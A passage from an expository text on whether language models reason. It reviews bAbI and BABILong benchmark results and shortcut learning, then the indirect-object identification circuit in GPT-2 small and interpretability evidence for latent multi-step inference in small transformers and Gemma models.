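The N-gram classifier predicts the answer from words and short phrases in the sentences that share a word with the question. The LSTM is an older type of neural network that reads the story in order and then answers. A memory network picks the sentence that best matches the question, then the sentence that best matches both the question and the sentence already picked, and then chooses an answer word. The memory network had an advantage over the LSTM because its training data marked which sentences were relevant.

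The memory network's scores closely follow its design. Two lookups were enough for task 2 but not for tasks 3 and 16, which need more than two facts. When Weston and colleagues let the network set the number of lookups, its score on both tasks rose to 100%. Every answer was one word long, so the improvement came from the number of lookups before it. We know the system combined several facts because its builders designed it to do so. A language model has no such labelled stages, so evidence about its internal steps has to come from other experiments.

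Even the extended network failed four tasks. It scored 85% on counting, 91% on lists, 65% on the relative positions of objects and 36% on finding routes.

### Answering without the question or the story

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested whether a system needs both the story and the question. They trained another kind of memory network on normal data and on two corrupted versions. In one version, each story kept its answer but came with a random question. In the other, the question kept its answer but the story was random. A network trained on the first version can learn only what the story reveals about the answer, and a network trained on the second can learn only what the question reveals. For seven of the tasks, the scores in percent were:

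| Task | Story and question | Question only | Story only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (where a person is) | 100 | 18 | 53 |
| 2 (where an object is) | 100 | 17 | 86 |
| 3 (where an object was) | 39 | 22 | 60 |
| 15 (deduction) | 100 | 34 | 64 |
| 16 (induction) | 48 | 26 | 47 |
| 18 (size) | 93 | 91 | 53 |
| 20 (motives) | 100 | 70 | 100 |

On 14 of the 20 tasks, the network got more than half of the answers right without being given the real question. Kaushik and Lipton conclude that some of the tasks are easier than one might think.

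The most obvious shortcut is in task 18, which asks questions such as whether a box will fit in a suitcase. The network did almost as well without the story as with it, presumably because boxes and suitcases have the same relative sizes in every story. A correct answer to such a question is therefore not evidence that the system used the story.

The question alone helped much less in tasks 1 to 3, where the question-only scores were 18%, 17% and 22%. A system would score about the same by always naming the most common place in each task, which Kuratov and colleagues report is the answer to 18.7%, 18.7% and 21.5% of the questions.

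The 86% for task 2 without the question is harder to interpret. In the example about John and Bob, the football is the only object, so a network that isn't given the question can predict that it will be about the football, but it still has to locate it. The high score therefore shows that the question is often predictable. The network might still have combined facts to find the answer, or it might have used something like the last-place rule.

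The scores for tasks 3 and 16 reflect this particular network more than the tasks. On task 3, it did better without the question than with it, so it had not learned the task properly. On task 16, its score with the question was poor, so matching that score without the question shows little.

### Old skills in new combinations

A system may also pass because the test stories closely resemble the training stories. *Dyna-bAbI* (Tamari, Richardson and colleagues, 2022) tests this with a new story generator. It describes each task by its events, linguistic constructions and question types. For instance, task 2 has people carrying objects, and task 11 has pronouns, as in "Daniel was in the kitchen. Then he went to the studio." We might expect a system that has learned both to handle a story in which "he" carries the football, even though no training story combines them.

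In general, let C₁, C₂, …, Cₘ be the sets of elements in the m training tasks. The elements of the mixed test are

C(test) = C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₘ

and no single training task contains all of them. The system has therefore met every element of the test, but not every combination. This ability is called compositional generalisation.

Tamari and colleagues trained systems on the original stories from groups of 2, 7 and 12 tasks, with 9,000 training questions per task. STM is a network designed for problems like bAbI. T5 is a general language model that had already learned from large amounts of ordinary text. Their scores in percent were:

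| Training tasks | STM, original test | STM, mixed test | T5, original test | T5, mixed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9 | 67.6 | 99.9 | 98.1 |
| 7 | 99.4 | 26.7 | 99.8 | 49.6 |
| 12 | 99.3 | 35.7 | 99.5 | 67.4 |

The two systems look equally good on the original tests, but the mixed tests show a large difference between them. Neither had learned to combine the skills reliably, although T5 managed the simplest combination, of objects and pronouns, almost perfectly.

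Besides requiring new combinations, the mixed test questions in the 12-task group depended on more facts than the training questions did, an average of 3.70 compared with 1.42. Some mixed questions also depended on something that the original tasks never test. When Mary gives the milk to John, both must be in the same place, but none of the original questions about giving concerns anyone's location.

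Tamari and colleagues tried two ways of improving the training data for the 12-task group. They first added more questions to the old stories, for a total of 368,831 training questions, and T5 scored 72.2% on the mixed test. When they instead used more varied stories with 24,772 questions, it scored 84.8%. In the 7-task group, varied stories raised T5's score to 95.8%. T5 could therefore learn much of what the mixed tests required, but it had not learned this from the original stories.

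Even after the varied training, T5 could correctly say where a person was and then answer "maybe" when asked whether the person was in that place. The error seems to have come from another sentence in the story, about someone who was in one of two places. A system that worked out the location by a general procedure should answer both questions correctly. Tamari and colleagues suggest that T5 had learned shortcuts suited to particular pairings of story and question.

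### A flawed test of a real skill

Defenders of bAbI can accept all of these results and reply that the skill is real even if the test is flawed. To say where a carried object is, someone who has only the story must connect the object to its carrier and the carrier to a place. If a system can get the answer by a shortcut, the test needs better stories, but the task may still sometimes require inference, and some systems that pass may not have used the shortcut.

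Results from Tamari and colleagues support this reply. They compared bAbI with SQuAD, a set of human-written questions about passages of real text. If a synthetic test measures something useful, the systems that do best on it should also tend to do best on SQuAD. For the original bAbI tasks, the correlation across 20 systems was never higher than 0.08. For the mixed test of seven tasks, it was 0.92. Scores on the same kind of artificial story can therefore track SQuAD scores much more closely when the test is built with more care.

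The correlation doesn't prove that the mixed test measures reasoning. Half of the 20 systems had learned from ordinary text beforehand, and the difference between them and the other half may account for much of the correlation. The reply also applies only to the skill, not to any particular score. T5's 99.5% on the original stories, for example, was not proof that it could follow objects and people in general.

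### Direct answers and written steps in 2022

Creswell and colleagues used bAbI to compare answering directly with writing out steps. They tested two models from DeepMind's Gopher family, with 7 billion and 280 billion parameters. Five of the ten tasks came from bAbI (tasks 1, 2, 3, 15 and 16), and the other five were sets of logic problems from a collection called ProofWriter. They gave the model five solved examples before each problem.

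The examples contained only the answers in the direct condition, but also included the relevant facts in the chain-of-thought condition. In an example for task 2, Daniel got the apple and later went to the bedroom, so the apple is in the bedroom.

Selection-Inference, their own method, splits this into two stages. The model first scores the sentences of the story and selects the most probable ones as relevant. It then receives only these sentences, without the question, and writes a conclusion. For a question about what Emily fears, the selection might be that Emily is a cat and that cats are afraid of wolves, and the conclusion would be that Emily is afraid of wolves. Because the second stage can't see the question, the conclusion has to come from the selected facts. The average scores on the ten tasks were:

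| How the model answered | 7 billion parameters | 280 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, in its own words | 2.9% | 31.2% |
| Directly, by choosing among options | 57.3% | 51.5% |
| With a chain of thought | 41.3% | 44.0% |
| With Selection-Inference | 58.8% | not tested |

Creswell and colleagues also give averages for the ProofWriter problems. If every task has the same weight, their figures imply that the smaller model averaged about 6% on the bAbI tasks when it answered directly and 67% with a chain of thought, while the larger model averaged about 31% and 67%. With Selection-Inference, the smaller model averaged about 60%, with a perfect score on task 15.

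These results do not establish that the models could reason only when they wrote the steps down, because much of the apparent benefit of written steps may have come from showing the model how to phrase an answer. The smaller model's direct answers to the ProofWriter problems were right 0.34% of the time, although the only possible answers were "true" and "false" and random guessing would have got half of them right. The model must have been failing to give its answer in the expected form, which would make its direct score low whether or not it could solve the problems. When it only had to choose among options, it reached 57.3%, close to its score with Selection-Inference, although the two scores are not strictly comparable because guessing is easier with options.

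This also complicates the prerequisite argument. A failure reveals a missing skill only if the system understood what kind of answer to give.

### bAbI stories hidden in books

BABILong makes the tasks harder by scattering the bAbI sentences through text from books. In one example, "Sandra moved to the kitchen" appears in the middle of a complaint about newspaper headlines. Kuratov and colleagues supply versions of up to 10 million tokens. Their instructions include the rules of the world, such as that a dropped object stays where it is. Their sample answers contain no intermediate steps, though most are short sentences such as "The bottle is in the balcony" rather than single words.

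A 2024 study tested more than 30 models. With no added text, the median score was 99% on task 1, 64% on task 2 and 38% on task 3. Scores fell when the story's sentences were hidden in text from books. Most models then scored above 85% on task 1 only up to about 4,000 tokens, and none reached 85% on task 2. These models are now old, but their results show that questions which needed more facts were harder even when the story was short.

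Kuratov and colleagues also tried a search program that finds the sentences most similar to the question and passes only those to the model. On task 2 this did worse than random guessing. For the question "Where is the milk?", the program may find "Mary got the milk there" but miss "Mary travelled to the hallway", which doesn't mention milk and is relevant only because Mary has it. This is some of the best evidence that task 2 requires more than finding a sentence that resembles the question.

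Models that succeed at the same task may have learned different things from it. Kuratov and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B on task 1, and both then scored above 90% on it. GPT-3.5 also improved on tasks 2 to 5, but Mistral-7B got worse at them.

### What a near-perfect score means now

The original bAbI tasks stopped separating good systems from each other years ago, as the scores of STM and T5 show. BABILong seems to have reached the same point. AIMS's *BABILong*, an undated entry in a Stanford database of test results, marks the test as saturated, meaning that scores are too high to distinguish well between models. The label applies to BABILong as a whole, so we can't tell from it how a given model does on, for example, task 3 in a very long text.

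Memorisation is another concern, because the original stories have been public since 2015 and the ready-made BABILong test sets are public too. A tester can generate new stories, but unless the generator changes, they will have the same small vocabulary and sentence patterns. Kuratov and colleagues' claim that generated tests are immune to memorisation is therefore too strong. They also found that very small models, with about 130 million parameters, could do well after training on a single task, and they point out that the limited vocabulary helps such models pick out the bAbI sentences from the surrounding text.

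A near-perfect score today therefore shows that a model lacks none of the skills in the form bAbI tests. By the reasoning of Weston and colleagues, this removes one reason to deny that the model can reason, but doesn't show that it does. The score would be stronger evidence if the model also answered correctly when John puts the football down and walks away, when the story combines elements that the standard tasks keep separate, and when "Where is the football?" is changed to "Is the football in the playground?".

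## Indirect-object identification in GPT-2 small

Scores on bAbI don't show how a system arrives at its answers, but researchers have traced much of the computation behind the answers on another task, called indirect-object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary". In the last clause, John is the subject and Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink.

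A program generates the sentences by filling 15 templates with first names, places and objects, all single tokens. The recipient's name comes first in some sentences ("Mary and John") and the giver's name comes first in others ("John and Mary").

GPT-2 small is a base model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, which is tiny by today's standards. On 100,000 sentences, it gave the recipient's name a higher score than the giver's 99.3% of the time. The mean logit difference was 3.56, and a difference that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The mean probability of the right name was only 49%, because a sentence like this can also continue with words such as "the" or "her".

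### Why the same model also scores 80%

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, report an accuracy of 79.7% for GPT-2 small on 300 sentences of this kind. They scored the model more strictly than Wang and colleagues did, letting it write the next few tokens and counting a success only if the first word was the recipient's name. A model that continues "John gave a drink to" with "the" fails this test, but it passes Wang and colleagues' test if "Mary" scores higher than "John".

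In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) compared only the two names, as Wang and colleagues had done, and found 884 errors in 100,000 sentences, an accuracy of 99.1%. The scoring method therefore probably explains most of the gap, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi also used fewer templates, names and objects.

Most of the failures that Moghadasi and Ghaderi found involve a single object. The model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences in which someone gave "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. In four further random samples, it failed on at least 75% of the sentences about keys. This is plausibly because people often write phrases like "the keys to the house", which makes "the" a natural next word. Answering "the" would fail the strict test without showing that the model confused John and Mary.

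Moghadasi and Ghaderi also looked for the cause inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that redescribes a model's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The feature most strongly associated with failure was labeled "cryptographic keys", and it was almost inactive except when the object was "the keys". Removing the feature lowered accuracy on the sentences about keys from 6.7% to 4.4% instead of raising it, and in the other four samples a different feature had the strongest association. The association is therefore weak evidence that the model failed because it confused door keys with encryption keys, since a feature can be active during an error without causing it.

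### Tracing the answer backwards

Wang and colleagues looked for causes by changing the model's activations. Ordinary activation patching replaces a head's output for every later component, so it can't show whether the head affects the final scores directly or through other heads. They therefore introduced path patching, which changes only what one head sends directly to a chosen receiver:

1. They run the model on the original sentence and on one with three unrelated names, such as "When Paul and Ruth went to the store, Anna gave a drink to", and save the activations from both.
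2. They run the original sentence again and hold every attention head at its original output, except the head they are testing, which gets its output from the other sentence. They save what the receiver now gets as its input.
3. They run the original sentence once more with this saved input in place of the receiver's usual one. Everything after the receiver runs normally.

The sentence about Paul, Ruth and Anna repeats no name, so the replacement removes any information the head was passing on about the repetition of "John". If the logit difference falls, that information was raising the logit of "Mary" relative to "John".

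Wang and colleagues began at the end of the model, with the final scores as the receiver. Patching three heads in the tenth and eleventh layers sharply lowered the logit difference. These heads, which they called name movers, draw mostly on the position of "Mary" and copy the name they find there. To check that the heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it drew entirely on a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

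Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers draw on "Mary" and not on "John". An attention head computes a query at the current position, compares it with a key at each position it can draw on, and draws most on the positions whose keys match best. Wang and colleagues made the name movers' queries the receiver and found four heads that influence those queries. When they patched all four, the name movers drew less on "Mary" and more on the first "John". They called these heads S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject.

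The S-inhibition heads get their information mainly from the second "John". Two more rounds of path patching revealed which heads detect the repeated name at that position, and which heads supply some of those detecting heads with information. The full circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes. Researchers number layers and heads from zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer.

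| Class | Heads | Where they write | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | Record that the word before "went" is "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | Find the first "John" and record its position |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | Find "went", the word after the first "John", and record the same position |
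| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | Take over the copying if researchers disable the name movers |

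When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads unexpectedly compensated. The purpose of the negative heads is unclear, though they may keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

### The example from beginning to end

Wang and colleagues summarise the circuit as a three-step rule: find the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John), drop any name that occurs more than once (John), and output the remaining name (Mary).

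In the example, the previous-token heads first record at "went" that the preceding word was "John". When the model processes the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend directly to the first one. The induction heads instead attend to "went", because it is marked as following an earlier "John". Both groups add information about the position of the first "John" to the residual stream at the second.

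The S-inhibition heads collect this information at the final "to", and the name movers use it in their queries. As a result, the name movers draw mainly on "Mary" instead of on both names, and copy it, raising its score above that of "John".

The circuit matches the three-step rule only loosely. No head lists the names, but the name movers tend to draw on names anyway, which supplies the candidates. The duplicate-token and induction heads only detect the repetition, which is all the second step needs from them.

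What the S-inhibition heads pass on is mostly a position. Wang and colleagues distinguished two signals, one with the identity of the repeated name (avoid "John") and one with its location (avoid the fourth word). To separate them, they took the S-inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences and patched them into the original. If the altered sentence swaps the two names in the first clause, for example, the repeated name is still "John" but its first occurrence is where "Mary" used to be. The mean logit differences were:

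| Signal about the name | Original position | Reversed position |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Let P be 1 if the position signal is the original and −1 if it is reversed, and let T be 1, 0 or −1 if the name signal is the original, random or reversed. Wang and colleagues found that

logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

so the position matters more than twice as much as the name. When both signals were reversed, the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary" before. The words of the prompt were the same in both cases. Only the intermediate result had changed.

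In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) narrowed this position information down to a single direction in the model's activations and confirmed with further experiments that the model relies on it. They also found a direction in a feed-forward block that seemed to do the same job, although that block contributes almost nothing to the task. Patching along a direction can activate a path that the model does not normally use, so a successful patch doesn't always show how the model produced its answer.

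### Three tests of the circuit

To check their explanation, Wang and colleagues disabled attention heads by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps the grammar. Let F(M) be the mean logit difference of the full model, and let F(C) be the mean logit difference when they disable every attention head outside the circuit.

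The faithfulness criterion requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. The difference was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's score of 3.56.

But suppose that a model contained two copies of the same mechanism, and researchers found only one. That copy would be perfectly faithful, yet if they disabled it, the model would continue to work while the circuit would not. The completeness criterion rules out such cases by requiring that, for every set K of heads in the circuit,

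|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small. Finally, the minimality criterion excludes heads that do nothing. For every head v in the circuit, there must be some set K such that removing v as well as K changes the circuit's performance noticeably.

The circuit passed the minimality test, though some heads changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value. The completeness results were mixed. There are too many sets of heads to test them all, so Wang and colleagues tried random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets chosen by a search for the largest gap. The gaps were small for the random sets and the classes, but the search found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what the sets had in common.

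"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested a simpler circuit with 13 heads. Its performance was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's, but removing random sets of heads from both the circuit and the model was enough to show that the circuit was incomplete. A circuit can thus closely match a model's average performance and still leave out much of what the model does.

The explanation also omits the feed-forward blocks, which were left running in the circuit tests. When Wang and colleagues disabled all of them except the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the 26 heads depend on these blocks.

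Zhang and colleagues found a further weakness by looking at the rare sentences on which GPT-2 small ranks the giver's name higher. If the circuit explains how the model chooses, it should make the same mistakes. With the other heads disabled as in Wang and colleagues' work, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the rest, the circuit gave the right name. The circuit's high faithfulness score had hidden this because the model makes errors on less than 1% of the sentences.

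To find what was missing, Zhang and colleagues then restored 63 outputs of disabled heads at particular positions. On new sentences, the share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14% to 75%. Some of the restored heads carry information about the object. When Zhang and colleagues replaced this information with what the heads would have carried if the object had been a snack, the circuit switched back to the right name in 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. In those sentences, what John gave affected which name the circuit chose, although the object isn't part of the three-step rule.

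### Elimination as a form of reasoning

Some researchers readily describe the task as reasoning. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, calls the computation a "reasoning pipeline" and says the model must infer the right name. The circuit gives this description some support, though the answer "Mary" alone would not justify it.

The heads work in four stages, in successively later layers, so each stage can build on the result of the one before within a single forward pass. Previous-token heads pass their output to induction heads, which pass theirs to S-inhibition heads, which direct the name movers. The stages also pass on an intermediate result that doesn't appear in the answer. When Wang and colleagues reversed this result, the conclusion changed accordingly.

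The pattern of inference is familiar. Someone who knows that the answer is Mary or John, and rules out John, can conclude that it is Mary. The circuit applies this procedure to many different names, as Shea's criterion for inference requires. Its main duplicate-token and induction heads are more general still, since they also detect repetitions in sequences of random tokens. The inference is very simple, but the accounts of reasoning as a process don't require it to be difficult.

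### Repetition and giving

The case against calling it reasoning is that the model and a person rule out John on different grounds. A person rules him out because he is the one giving the drink, and people don't usually give drinks to themselves. According to the three-step rule, the model rules him out because his name has occurred twice, so it would treat "John gave a drink to" and "John stole a drink from" the same way.

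Wang and colleagues describe the task as predicting the name that is not the subject of the last clause. They attribute a different rule to the circuit, but both rules give the same answer on every standard sentence, because the subject of the last clause is always the repeated name. We therefore can't tell from the 99.3% which rule the model follows. The same problem arose with the bAbI stories in which nobody puts anything down.

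To separate the rules, Wang and colleagues also repeated the recipient's name by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives her the milk. Both names then occur twice, but the recipient is still Mary. As a control, they inserted the same kind of sentence about John.

| Sentences | Mean logit difference | Mean probability of the right name | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
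| Standard | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence about the giver | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence about the recipient | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control shows that the extra length did not make the task harder. Mentioning John a third time even made it slightly easier, as we would expect if the model uses repetition to rule him out. If the model relied only on who was giving the milk, the added text about Mary's day would not have affected it.

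One reader of the paper objected that the model's heuristic is simply wrong, and that such sentences can trick the model because it "cheats" with a rule that often works without properly understanding the situation. If the task is supposed to test whether a model understands giving, the objection is fair and the repetition rule is a shortcut. But the model may still be reasoning because, as Broome points out, someone who faithfully follows a bad rule is still reasoning. For example, a detective who always suspects the last person to leave the house may reason from that poor principle to a culprit.

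The objection also does not fully explain the model's successes. If GPT-2 small followed only the three-step rule, it could not choose between two repeated names and would be wrong about half the time. It was wrong less than a quarter of the time, so something other than a count of repetitions must favour the recipient.

### When both names repeat

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, investigated this with two kinds of sentence in which the rule should fail. In one, both names occur twice, as in the test by Wang and colleagues. In the other, an added sentence, such as "Mary sat on a bench", makes the recipient's name occur three times and the giver's twice, so dropping the most repeated name would give the wrong answer.

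They generated 200 sentences of each kind and measured the mean logit difference for the full model, for the original circuit, and for a version of the circuit to which they added connections:

| Sentences | Full model | Original circuit | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.484 | 3.119 | no additions |
| Recipient's name twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.621 |
| Recipient's name three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 0.974 |

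The full model did worse on these sentences but still gave the right name a higher logit on average. The original circuit handled them with almost no difficulty, even though the rule it supposedly follows should fail on them. With three mentions of Mary, the circuit's logit difference was more than two and a half times the full model's.

This success was an artefact of how researchers test circuits. In the original circuit, only the second "John" has a connection to the duplicate-token heads, because no other name repeats in the standard sentences. When Nainani and colleagues disabled everything outside the circuit, they removed any information about the repetition of "Mary". This left only the information that "John" occurred twice, so the circuit ruled out "John" every time. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 hacking", after the label for the second occurrence of the subject's name, and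 they stress that the full model does not solve the task this way.

They then looked for the circuit the model does use. It contains the same 26 heads, but the extra mentions of "Mary" also feed into them. The original circuit has 110 connections, and this one adds 10 when the recipient's name occurs twice and 20 when it occurs three times. The added connections make the circuit perform worse, which is expected because the full model also does worse on these sentences.

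The S-inhibition heads now receive evidence against both names, so something else must determine which name the model outputs. Two of these heads, 7.3 and 7.9, still draw mostly on the second "John", whereas head 8.6 attends about equally to the later mentions of John and Mary. This helps explain why the model is usually right but less sure. The model also does better when the recipient's name comes first in the sentence, and head 2.2 favours whichever name came first. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found subtle differences between the two orders even in standard sentences, though its results otherwise agree closely with the original circuit.

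None of this shows that the model tracks who is giving. The order of the first two names doesn't indicate who the giver is. In all the example sentences from Nainani and colleagues, the giver is also the last person mentioned before the blank, so a head that draws on the second "John" may be responding to the grammatical subject or just to the most recent name. A sentence ending "John, who was taller than Mary, gave a drink to" could distinguish these possibilities, because John is still the giver but Mary is the last person mentioned.

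The prompt variants still weaken both the simplest argument against reasoning, that the model only counts names, and the simplest argument for it, that the model follows a three-step elimination. The three-step account describes the model well only on the kind of sentence that led researchers to it.

### A network with two attention heads

If a model can solve the task without a series of steps, the right answer doesn't show that it went through one. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained very small transformers on a symbolic version of the task, without verbs, places or objects. Each item has a start marker, two names, one of these names again, a second marker and then the answer. Without the markers, an item might be "John Mary John", followed by "Mary". With six names, there are 6 × 5 × 2 = 60 possible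 sequences.

The networks had no feed-forward blocks, and their residual streams held only eight numbers per position. A network with a single attention head learned that the answer was one of the two names in the sequence, but gave each a probability of about 50%. A network with two heads in the same layer answered perfectly.

Adhikari found that the two heads divide the work. The output of one is close to the sum of the vectors for the two names, and the output of the other is close to their difference. Because the model adds the heads' outputs together, the wrong name cancels out:

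(Mary + John) + (Mary − John) = 2 × Mary

The real outputs don't match this formula exactly, but it shows how the network can eliminate John without first computing a conclusion about him and then using it. Both heads work in parallel, and neither uses the other's result.

The rigid format makes this easier. The third name in the sequence is always the one to reject, so a network could subtract whatever name is in that position without detecting that it is a repetition. Position does seem to matter, since accuracy fell to about 70% when Adhikari trained the network without information about token order. The perfect score also calls for caution, because every round of training included all 60 sequences, leaving none for testing.

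Adhikari then trained another network, with two layers and one head in each, and it did about as well. Unlike the first network, this one works in stages. When Adhikari removed the first layer's output from the second layer's queries, the network lost almost all of its accuracy. The two networks give the same one-word answers to the same questions, so nobody could tell from the answers that only the second network passes an intermediate result from layer to layer.

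So the symbolic task does not require successive steps. The natural version is harder because the model must pick out the names among other words and handle varied sentences, but the main task is still the same choice between two names. A right answer is therefore weak evidence that the model worked in stages.

GPT-2 small does not seem to use the two-head method, because path patching shows that its heads depend on one another's results. It learned from ordinary text and had to predict all kinds of words. Adhikari suggests that models with such broad training may develop circuits that are more complicated than a single task needs. If so, GPT-2 small takes several steps to solve a problem that needs only one. Those steps are still real, just as they are when a person works out 5 × 4 by adding 5 four times.

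## Several inference steps behind a single word

Adhikari's two small networks gave the same answers, but only one passed an intermediate result from layer to layer. Researchers therefore have to look inside a model for intermediate results to find out whether it went through several steps before producing a word. They have done this with networks trained only on a puzzle and with models trained on ordinary text.

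### What would show a hidden step

The question "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" can be answered in two steps. Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. The number 86 appears in neither the question nor the answer, so a model that reaches "radon" this way must represent 86 internally.

First, the model's activations must represent the intermediate result. Researchers often check this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from the activations. But a probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information, since networks compute many things that don't affect the output.

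The answer must therefore also change predictably with the intermediate result. If researchers replace the representation of 86 with one of 79, the model should answer "gold", which we would expect only if it looks up an element by the number it has just worked out. Worse performance alone isn't enough, because damage to almost any important component would cause it.

Finally, the experiment must exclude shortcuts. A shortcut can exist alongside a real intermediate step, and then either could have produced the answer.

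Below, a model counts as reasoning latently if it represents the intermediate result, changing that result changes the answer accordingly, and shortcuts are ruled out. The name-selection circuit in GPT-2 small meets the first two conditions, because reversing the signal about position reversed the answer, but it is debatable whether the circuit's repetition rule is itself a shortcut.

The training data also matters. A network trained only on one puzzle can show what a transformer can compute in one pass, but not that a model learns to do this from ordinary text.

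### Climbing a tree in one pass

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024), Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues trained a small transformer to find paths through trees. Each tree has 16 nodes, connected by edges that lead from a single root down to the leaves, which have no edges below them. The prompt lists each edge as a pair of nodes and names one leaf as the goal. The network must write the path from the root to that leaf, one node per token.

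Suppose the edges include R→A, R→B, A→C, B→D and C→G, and the network has to get from R to G. The right first token is A. The two edges from R don't show whether to choose A or B, and the network has not yet written anything that could help. A person might work backwards from G. C leads to G, A leads to C, and R leads to A, so the path starts with A.

The network has six layers with one attention head each. After training on 150,000 random trees, it wrote the entire path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 trees that it had not seen before. Brinkmann and colleagues found that it also works backwards. In the example, it would do the following:

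1. In the first layer, the head copies the start of each edge to the position of its end, so that the position of C in A→C holds both nodes. It also copies the goal, G, to the final position.
2. In the second layer, the head finds the edge that ends in G and copies its start, C, to the final position.
3. In the third layer, the head finds the edge that ends in C and copies A. In the fourth, it finds the edge that ends in A and copies R, which is where the path begins.

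Every layer after the first can climb one edge, so the network can climb five in a single pass.

A probe confirmed the first step. After the first layer, it could read both nodes of an edge from the position of the end node with a score of 1.00 out of 1, compared with 0.11 before that layer. To test the climbing, Brinkmann and colleagues used causal scrubbing, which replaces an activation with one from another input that should represent the same thing. If the head in the third layer really writes the node two edges above the goal, then its output from any other tree with the same node in that place should work just as well. They measured how much of the network's performance survived:

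share recovered = (L(scrubbed) − L(random)) / (L(model) − L(random))

L is the loss, a measure of error, for the altered network, random guessing and the intact network. The share was close to 100% for paths of up to five edges.

A head that did nothing would also pass this test, because replacing its output would make no difference. But the network has only one head per layer, and only heads can bring information about the tree to the final position. They can't all be doing nothing if the network is right 99.7% of the time.

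When the goal is more than five edges away, the network also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It stores these pieces of path at positions it doesn't use for anything else, such as commas, and later joins them to the piece at the final position. Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the stored pieces with activations from other trees. This had no effect on the answer when the goal was up to four edges away, almost none at five, and a large one beyond that, so the network relied on the stored pieces to reach the more distant goals.

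The network also uses a shortcut. Its last two layers raise the scores of the current node's children if those children are not leaves. This is often a good guess on long paths, since a leaf that isn't the goal is a dead end, but it doesn't involve working out where the goal is. So the network infers the next node when the goal is near, but relies partly on guessing when the goal is far away.

For paths of up to five edges, the evidence nearly meets the whole standard. However, the network was trained only on this task, and the detailed analysis covers only prompts that list the edges from the leaves upwards. Brinkmann and colleagues say their findings don't show that transformers can reason in general, but the findings do refute the claim that a transformer can't carry out several dependent steps before it writes its first token.

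### Finding the rule, then the fact

*A Implies B* (2024) looks for successive steps in Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B, three models that learned from ordinary text. One of its puzzles has the rules "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", and the facts that A is true, B is false and D is true. The question is whether C is true. The researchers didn't train the models on such puzzles, but they put four or six solved ones in the prompt.

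The expected reply is a short proof that begins "A is true", and the analysis is about the first token, "A". To get it right, a model has to find the rule that ends in C, look up the facts about A and B, and choose whichever is true. Gemma-2-9B gave a correct proof for about 83% of the puzzles with "or", and Mistral-7B for about 70%.

If the question asks about E instead of C, the right first token is "D". Activation patching between these two prompts led to 13 attention heads in Gemma-2-9B, which form four groups:

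| Group | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Rule-locating heads | Draw on the end of the rule "A or B implies C" and store information about it at the C in the question |
| Rule-moving heads | Bring this information to the final position |
| Fact-processing heads | Draw on the fact "A is true" |
| Decision heads | Draw on the letter A, the right first token |

To test whether these heads are sufficient, the researchers ran the model on the question about C but fixed all its other heads at their outputs for the question about E. The model still preferred "A" to "D", with 94% of its usual logit difference. They then also fixed one group of the 13 heads at a time. With the rule-locating heads fixed, the logit difference was −97% of its usual value, so the model preferred "D" almost as strongly as it normally prefers "A". The figure was −40% for the rule-moving heads, 17% for the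 fact-processing heads and −111% for the decision heads.

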